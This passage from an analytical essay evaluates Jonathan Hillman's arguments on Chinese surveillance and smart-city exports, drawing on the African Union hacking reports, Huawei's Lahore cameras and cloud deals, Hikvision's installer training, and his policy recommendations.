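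Economy's argument also depends on a very broad definition of the China model. She admits that no single definition exists, but counts corruption, secretive deals and debt-funded infrastructure among the model's elements. By that definition, almost any bad Belt and Road project would count as an export of the model. One of her own examples supports Hillman's emphasis on local institutions. Kenyan campaigners went to court over a Chinese-backed coal plant at Lamu, and the courts revoked its environmental licence.

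Some of the benefits she lists don't require other countries to adopt China's system either. In 2019, more than fifty countries backed China's policies in Xinjiang after the United States and 21 other democracies had condemned them. Most of China's supporters leaned authoritarian, as she says, but Beijing needed only their support at the UN.

Weber's report supports a position between the two. It finds no apparent "unified PRC strategy to export tech-enabled repression", and in its three case studies, Ecuador, Kyrgyzstan and Malaysia, governments used the equipment and training on offer without Beijing pushing them to misuse the technology. But the report also lists normalising China's surveillance-heavy form of social control among Beijing's policy goals, so it only partly supports Hillman. Beijing could welcome sales that further this goal without having organised them for that purpose.

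Weber also found that China, which revised its main export control law in 2020, still has no rule against selling technology to buyers who might use it for political repression. So the companies' willingness to sell to anyone, which Hillman treats as a commercial habit, is also something Beijing permits.

### Samantha Hoffman on "good" and "bad" uses

Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, testified beside Hillman in November 2021. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *China's Technological Surveillance Going Global, Expert Witnesses Warn* quotes her as objecting to sorting technology into "good" and "bad" uses. She argues that the Chinese party-state is preparing to exploit both. In *Double-Edged Sword*, she gives the example of a smart electricity meter, which makes bills more accurate but can help the police notice an unusual gathering in someone's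 home.

Hillman says telecommunications systems are "neither inherently good nor bad" and recommends looking at local contexts. The weakness in this view is that a well-run city with strong courts may still be sending useful data to a Chinese company. Hoffman cites a 2018 agreement under which Zimbabwe was to send its citizens' biometric data to the Chinese company CloudWalk, to help its software recognise more kinds of faces. The data would make CloudWalk's product more competitive, however Zimbabwe's police used the system. She adds that Chinese companies have no real power to refuse their government's demands for data, so a sale made purely for profit can become useful to the state later.

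She also argues that designers build political choices into the technology. A Chinese standard for facial recognition, which Hikvision and Dahua helped draft with police bodies, has fields for recording a person's ethnicity. Buyers can't easily remove such features. Still, Weber's team found no evidence that Chinese companies had sold surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments specifically to identify and repress ethnic minorities.

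Hoffman and Hillman disagree less than their language suggests. She told the hearing that some buyers are "genuinely seeking the best and most affordable technologies for problem-solving", and he warned the same hearing about the intelligence that China could gather. But her main concern is what Beijing can do with a system, while his line about neutral tools is about what the buyer does with it. She has stronger evidence that China has opportunities to use these systems than that it does use them. In her case study of a propaganda-linked Chinese company that collects data in 65 languages, she writes that it is "not immediately clear" what all the information will be for.

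## What dangers does he see for data security and civil liberties, and what would he do?

Hillman sees two dangers. Beijing or some other outsider could obtain the data that a country's Chinese-made systems collect, and the government that bought the systems could use them against its own people. He says much more about the first danger, and most of his remedies are ways of winning customers from Chinese companies. These remedies could keep some data from Beijing, but most would do little for people whose own government wants to watch them.

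The two dangers have different victims. A leak of data to Beijing harms the government that bought the system, as well as companies whose secrets pass through the network and citizens whose records are stored there, so that government has its own reasons to prevent one. When the police use cameras to follow a journalist, the government is doing the harm, and a perfectly secure system may suit it even better.

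In his 2021 testimony, Hillman describes the intelligence and coercive powers that China could gain, and gives examples of what he calls "digital dependency". He mentions civil liberties only briefly, as one of the public concerns that new city technology affects. That's surprising at a hearing subtitled "Platform for Repression in China and Abroad". Part of the reason is probably that he was advising American lawmakers on American interests.

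### The African Union's servers

Hillman told Congress as fact that servers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia had covertly sent data to Beijing every night for five years. The story comes from the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which relied on anonymous sources. According to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018), *Le Monde* reported that technicians had found the building's computers had been regularly copying data to servers in Shanghai since the Chinese-funded building opened in 2012. MyJoyOnline adds that the technicians noticed in January 2017 because network activity rose between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was empty. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2018), *Le Monde* also reported that the organisation had changed its servers and that Ethiopian experts had removed microphones from desks and walls.

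China's ambassador to the African Union called the report "preposterous and absurd". Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the organisation's commission, said that he had seen no evidence of spying. In February 2018 he called the allegations "totally false", as Africanews' *AU has no secret files, nothing for China to spy on* (2018) reports. His denial is weak evidence, because he was standing beside China's foreign minister and China had paid for the $200 million building. *Le Monde*'s account is detailed and plausible, but it relies on sources whom nobody outside the newspaper can question. Hillman's own research project had been more careful six months before his testimony. Its May 2021 paper for CSIS, *Huawei’s Global Cloud Strategy*, says that Chinese hackers had "reportedly" taken the data.

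A later theft from the same headquarters is better documented. Carrier Management (2020) carries a Reuters report on a five-page internal memo that blamed a Chinese hacking group nicknamed "Bronze President". According to VOA, Japan's computer emergency team had warned the African Union in January 2020 about unusual traffic between its network and the group. Technicians traced the traffic to servers in an annex, which were sending camera footage from across the campus to a website associated with the hackers. China denied involvement, and Chan notes in *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* that nobody has established exactly how much the hackers took.

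A written memo and a warning from an outside agency make this case stronger than *Le Monde*'s. It is also a different kind of case, because the memo describes hackers who took over servers, and hackers can do that to a camera network from any country. Buying from a non-Chinese company might close off one route to Beijing but leave this one open.

### Lahore's cameras

Hillman also told Congress that cameras in Pakistan "came equipped with hidden hardware while others malfunctioned". The hardware was Wi-Fi cards inside the camera cabinets of Huawei's safe city system in Lahore. The local authority running the system told Huawei to remove the cards in 2017 because of a "potential of misuse", according to a BBC report carried by Citi Newsroom. The authority said Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents, though a source on the project suggested that the reference was obscure. Huawei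 spoke of a "misunderstanding" and said the cards provided diagnostic information. Daily Pakistan's *Huawei WiFi modules removed from Safe City's surveillance system* reports that Huawei told the authority the cards would have let engineers fix faults without opening the cabinets.

Whether the cards were hidden is therefore disputed. They could have given someone access, but neither account reports that anyone used them to take data.

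Hillman left a more serious allegation out of his testimony. In a 2021 lawsuit, Business Efficiency Solutions, a contractor on the project, said Huawei had used software as "a backdoor from China into Lahore" to extract sensitive data, according to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan*. Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* reports Huawei's reply that there was no evidence it had ever put a backdoor in its products, and that the suit grew out of a long contract dispute. The Lahore authority looked into the claim, and its chief operating officer told an interviewer that it had found no evidence of data theft "so far", according to Technologistan. Neither the contractor nor the authority is neutral, since the contractor said Huawei hadn't paid for some of the contractor's software and the authority had its own project to defend.

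The malfunctions are the best-supported part of Hillman's sentence. In September 2022, ProPakistani (2022) reported that 2,500 of Lahore's 7,678 cameras were out of order and that almost 1,000 facial recognition cameras were faulty. The following June, Huawei agreed to make repairs that would get 6,500 cameras fully working by mid-August, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023). The faults are good evidence that Lahore got poor value for money, but they have no bearing on espionage.

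### Government records in Huawei's cloud

Huawei's cloud business could matter more for data security than street cameras do, because a government's data centre may hold people's tax files, health records and identity numbers, while a camera records where they go. By April 2021, Hillman's project at CSIS had found 70 deals, across 41 countries, in which Huawei sold cloud infrastructure or e-government services to foreign governments or state-owned companies. Some of the services handled elections, and others helped to run power plants in Saudi Arabia and fuel distribution in Brazil.

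As with safe city systems, most of the deals (77%) were in countries that Freedom House rated partly free or not free, and most (72%) were in middle-income countries. Nearly half of the deals with known start dates came after 2017, as American warnings about Huawei intensified. The project concluded that the warnings did not seem to be persuading governments in developing countries.

About 16% of the deals, or roughly 11, had run into security, operational or financial trouble. A leaked assessment found systematically poor security at a $53 million data centre in Papua New Guinea. In Cabo Verde, well-known ransomware that was several years old took the government's online services down for four days. Data centres in Ghana and Tanzania failed to attract enough users. CSIS has no matching figure for other suppliers, and government computing projects go wrong everywhere, so we can't conclude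 from the 16% that Huawei's are worse. CSIS also put some of the blame on buyers, noting that planners in Papua New Guinea hadn't budgeted properly for maintenance and the data centre fell into disrepair.

Poor security can expose people's data to anyone who looks for it, including criminals with no link to Beijing. Hillman told Chater that some safe city systems had left data unprotected, but he was answering a question about privacy inside China, so the people at risk were Chinese residents. His example doesn't show that a company that is careless at home will also be careless abroad, though it's reasonable to worry about that.

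Many of the officials who choose these systems may not be worried. Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security interviewed officials in emerging markets, some of whom told them, "We don't care about being listened to by the Chinese." Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025), in *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, add that Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had damaged Washington's credibility on the subject. An official who takes this view is also choosing for millions of citizens whose records are in the same building.

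### What Hikvision taught its installers

Hillman's most direct evidence about civil liberties comes from the Hikvision training course, which he took because the pandemic had stopped him from travelling. He told Chater he was struck by "the total absence of safeguards" in the lessons, which taught how to see more without even a brief warning to "check local regulations".

He doesn't say in the interview which course it was. Hikvision's *Take Your Business to the Professional Level with Our Certification Program* (2021) describes three tiers of training. The first covers camera basics and common installation problems, the second covers advanced functions and device settings, and the third covers network storage and thermal and panoramic cameras. Students need 80% on a final test. The topics listed are all technical, which fits what Hillman saw.

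The evidence is one man's account of one Hikvision course, with no Western manufacturer's course for comparison. A warning to check local regulations would help only where such regulations exist, and installers seldom decide whom the police search for or how long the police keep the footage. But Hikvision could easily have mentioned the law while training people to use facial recognition, and it apparently didn't.

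Hillman thinks the lack of safeguards helps Chinese companies at first, because they can accept customers whom a more cautious company might refuse. He expects the public to turn against systems without proper limits later, which would give other companies a chance to sell safer ones. He told Congress that careless suppliers might see their customer list shrink to "names they would not care to advertise".

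The Philippine case partly supports this. In 2018 the government agreed to a $400 million plan, with Chinese state financing, for Huawei to install 12,000 cameras. Legislators objected over privacy and cybersecurity, and the government scrapped the project in 2022, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. But the legislators pointed to Huawei's obligations under Chinese intelligence law, so they were worried at least partly about Beijing. Cancelling the project also required a legislature that could embarrass the government. A ruler who has bought cameras to watch the opposition won't see the missing safeguards as a defect, and people in such a country can't easily force him to change supplier.

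### What he would do

Hillman gave Congress 15 recommendations. Most of them follow from his belief that buyers in poorer countries usually care more about cost than security, and that warnings therefore won't work without affordable alternatives. He wanted the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in developing countries, to put more of its money into digital projects. He also proposed that the United States and its allies start with digital pilot projects, which are often cheaper and quicker than railways or power stations.

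Hillman did not want the United States to put up barriers at home while leaving other markets to China. When Chater reminded him that his book warns against "overreaction", he answered that defensive measures alone would not win the competition. If Washington only tells countries what to refuse, China's offer may be the only one they have. With several offers, they can bargain for better terms. He did not oppose restrictions on Chinese suppliers, but he thought they would not give poor countries the networks they need.

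Hillman proposes a "Sustainable Cities" certification. Cities that met standards for commercial viability, energy efficiency, social safeguards and data security could receive money and technical assistance, and qualified companies could get priority when bidding for work in them. This is his best idea for civil liberties, because it gives a mayor who mainly wants jobs and services a financial reason to accept limits on surveillance. But he doesn't specify the limits or say who would check that the police kept respecting them after certification, and a government that wanted no limits could choose not to apply.

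Hillman would also "put a price on security". Chinese bids often quote the cost of construction and leave out maintenance and operation. American experts would help governments estimate those costs, along with the likely cost of security failures, and add them to the bid. Suppose a Chinese system costs $80 million and a safer one $100 million. If the Chinese system has a one-in-ten chance of a serious breach that the other would prevent, the safer system is the better buy if a breach would cost more than $200 million. The method works for losses the buyer's government cares about. An official who doesn't mind Chinese eavesdropping will put its cost near zero, and one who wants to track dissidents may count that ability as a benefit.

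Hillman also wants countries to pass laws requiring governments to publish their contracts, and to share what they learn with one another. Buyers who now negotiate with China alone could then see what their neighbours paid. Citizens would benefit too, because they can't challenge a camera network in court or in parliament if they don't know what the police have bought. But the most secretive governments would have to pass these laws themselves.

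He would also pay for technical assistance and publicity campaigns to expose false claims about Chinese products, such as Huawei's crime figures for Kenya. This should persuade honest buyers, but it could harm civil liberties. Broken cameras waste public money but can't be used for surveillance, and a repressive government that learns its system is faulty may buy a better one.

Only one of Hillman's proposals would help citizens without their government's cooperation. He asked for more funding for the Open Technology Fund and for tools such as Tor, which hides what people do online, and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. These would help dissidents communicate and restore their websites after an attack, though encryption wouldn't stop street cameras from recording people's faces. More advanced tools would also make China's own controls more expensive to maintain.

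### Would another supplier protect citizens?

A cheaper system from a non-Chinese company would not, by itself, protect people from a government that wants to watch them. It might make things worse, because the police could afford more cameras. China's own police, for example, use technology from American companies, but this has not given people in China American legal protections. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (2022) uses Chinese procurement records to describe how public security bodies acquire and use this technology.

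In *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2022) expects the outcome to depend on the global market, politics inside each buyer's country and efforts to agree new norms for AI. Hillman's affordable alternatives would mainly affect the market. He also touches on norms, having urged Washington and Europe to promote "socially responsible standards" for AI surveillance at the UN's telecommunications agency. Domestic politics is the hardest of the three for outsiders to change, and Hillman's own argument about local contexts implies that it matters a great deal.

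Buyers often don't face a choice between a Chinese system and an American one, because a single system can combine parts from several countries. Chilukuri and Scanlon visited a surveillance company in São Paulo whose cameras combined Chinese hardware, American chips and American-sourced AI software. Brazilian police forces have used facial recognition from the French company Thales with Hikvision and Dahua cameras. A rule about the supplier's nationality would be hard to apply to such systems, but rules about who may search the footage and how long the police may keep it would apply wherever the parts came from.

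### How the alternatives have fared

Hillman wanted an affordable alternative, but by October 2025 the United States and its allies had "yet to develop a comprehensive smart city alternative", according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, who thank him for comments on their drafts. They put Hikvision and Dahua's combined share of global surveillance camera sales at 60%. But American companies were more active than many people realised. IBM, Cisco and Microsoft had all supplied smart city systems abroad, and Chilukuri and Scanlon describe China's lead in such projects as "modest" in the four countries they studied (Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia).

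Their figures don't show whether the Chinese companies have more or fewer customers than in 2021. They write that Chinese firms have exported smart city products to more than 100 countries, as Hillman also told Congress. For Huawei alone, they give 160 smart cities in one passage and more than 700 in another. The larger number matches an existing estimate for 2019. They also misreport Hillman and McCalpin's 71% as a share of the countries that bought safe city systems, when it is a share of the agreements.

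The G7 countries set out to mobilise $600 billion for infrastructure in poorer countries, and the United States had mobilised about $60 billion. In 2021, Hillman asked for new budget rules so that the Development Finance Corporation could make better use of its power to buy shares in projects. Chilukuri and Scanlon were still asking for such a change in 2025. An American programme similar to Hillman's idea of pricing security trained foreign officials to count a project's lifetime costs, but it was still small. In 2025, the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for feasibility studies and digital training. That July, it also ordered a new programme to export American AI, and Chilukuri and Scanlon urged the administration to prioritise smart city systems that respect democratic values.

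Costa Rica comes closest to a success for Hillman's approach, though the case concerns phone networks. After ransomware attacks in 2022, the United States gave the country $25 million for a cybersecurity centre and offered $300 million in credit to replace Huawei equipment. The following year, Costa Rica's president signed a decree that effectively kept Huawei out of the 5G auction. The second Trump administration then suspended foreign aid and cut the State Department, which delayed the money and frustrated the Costa Rican government.
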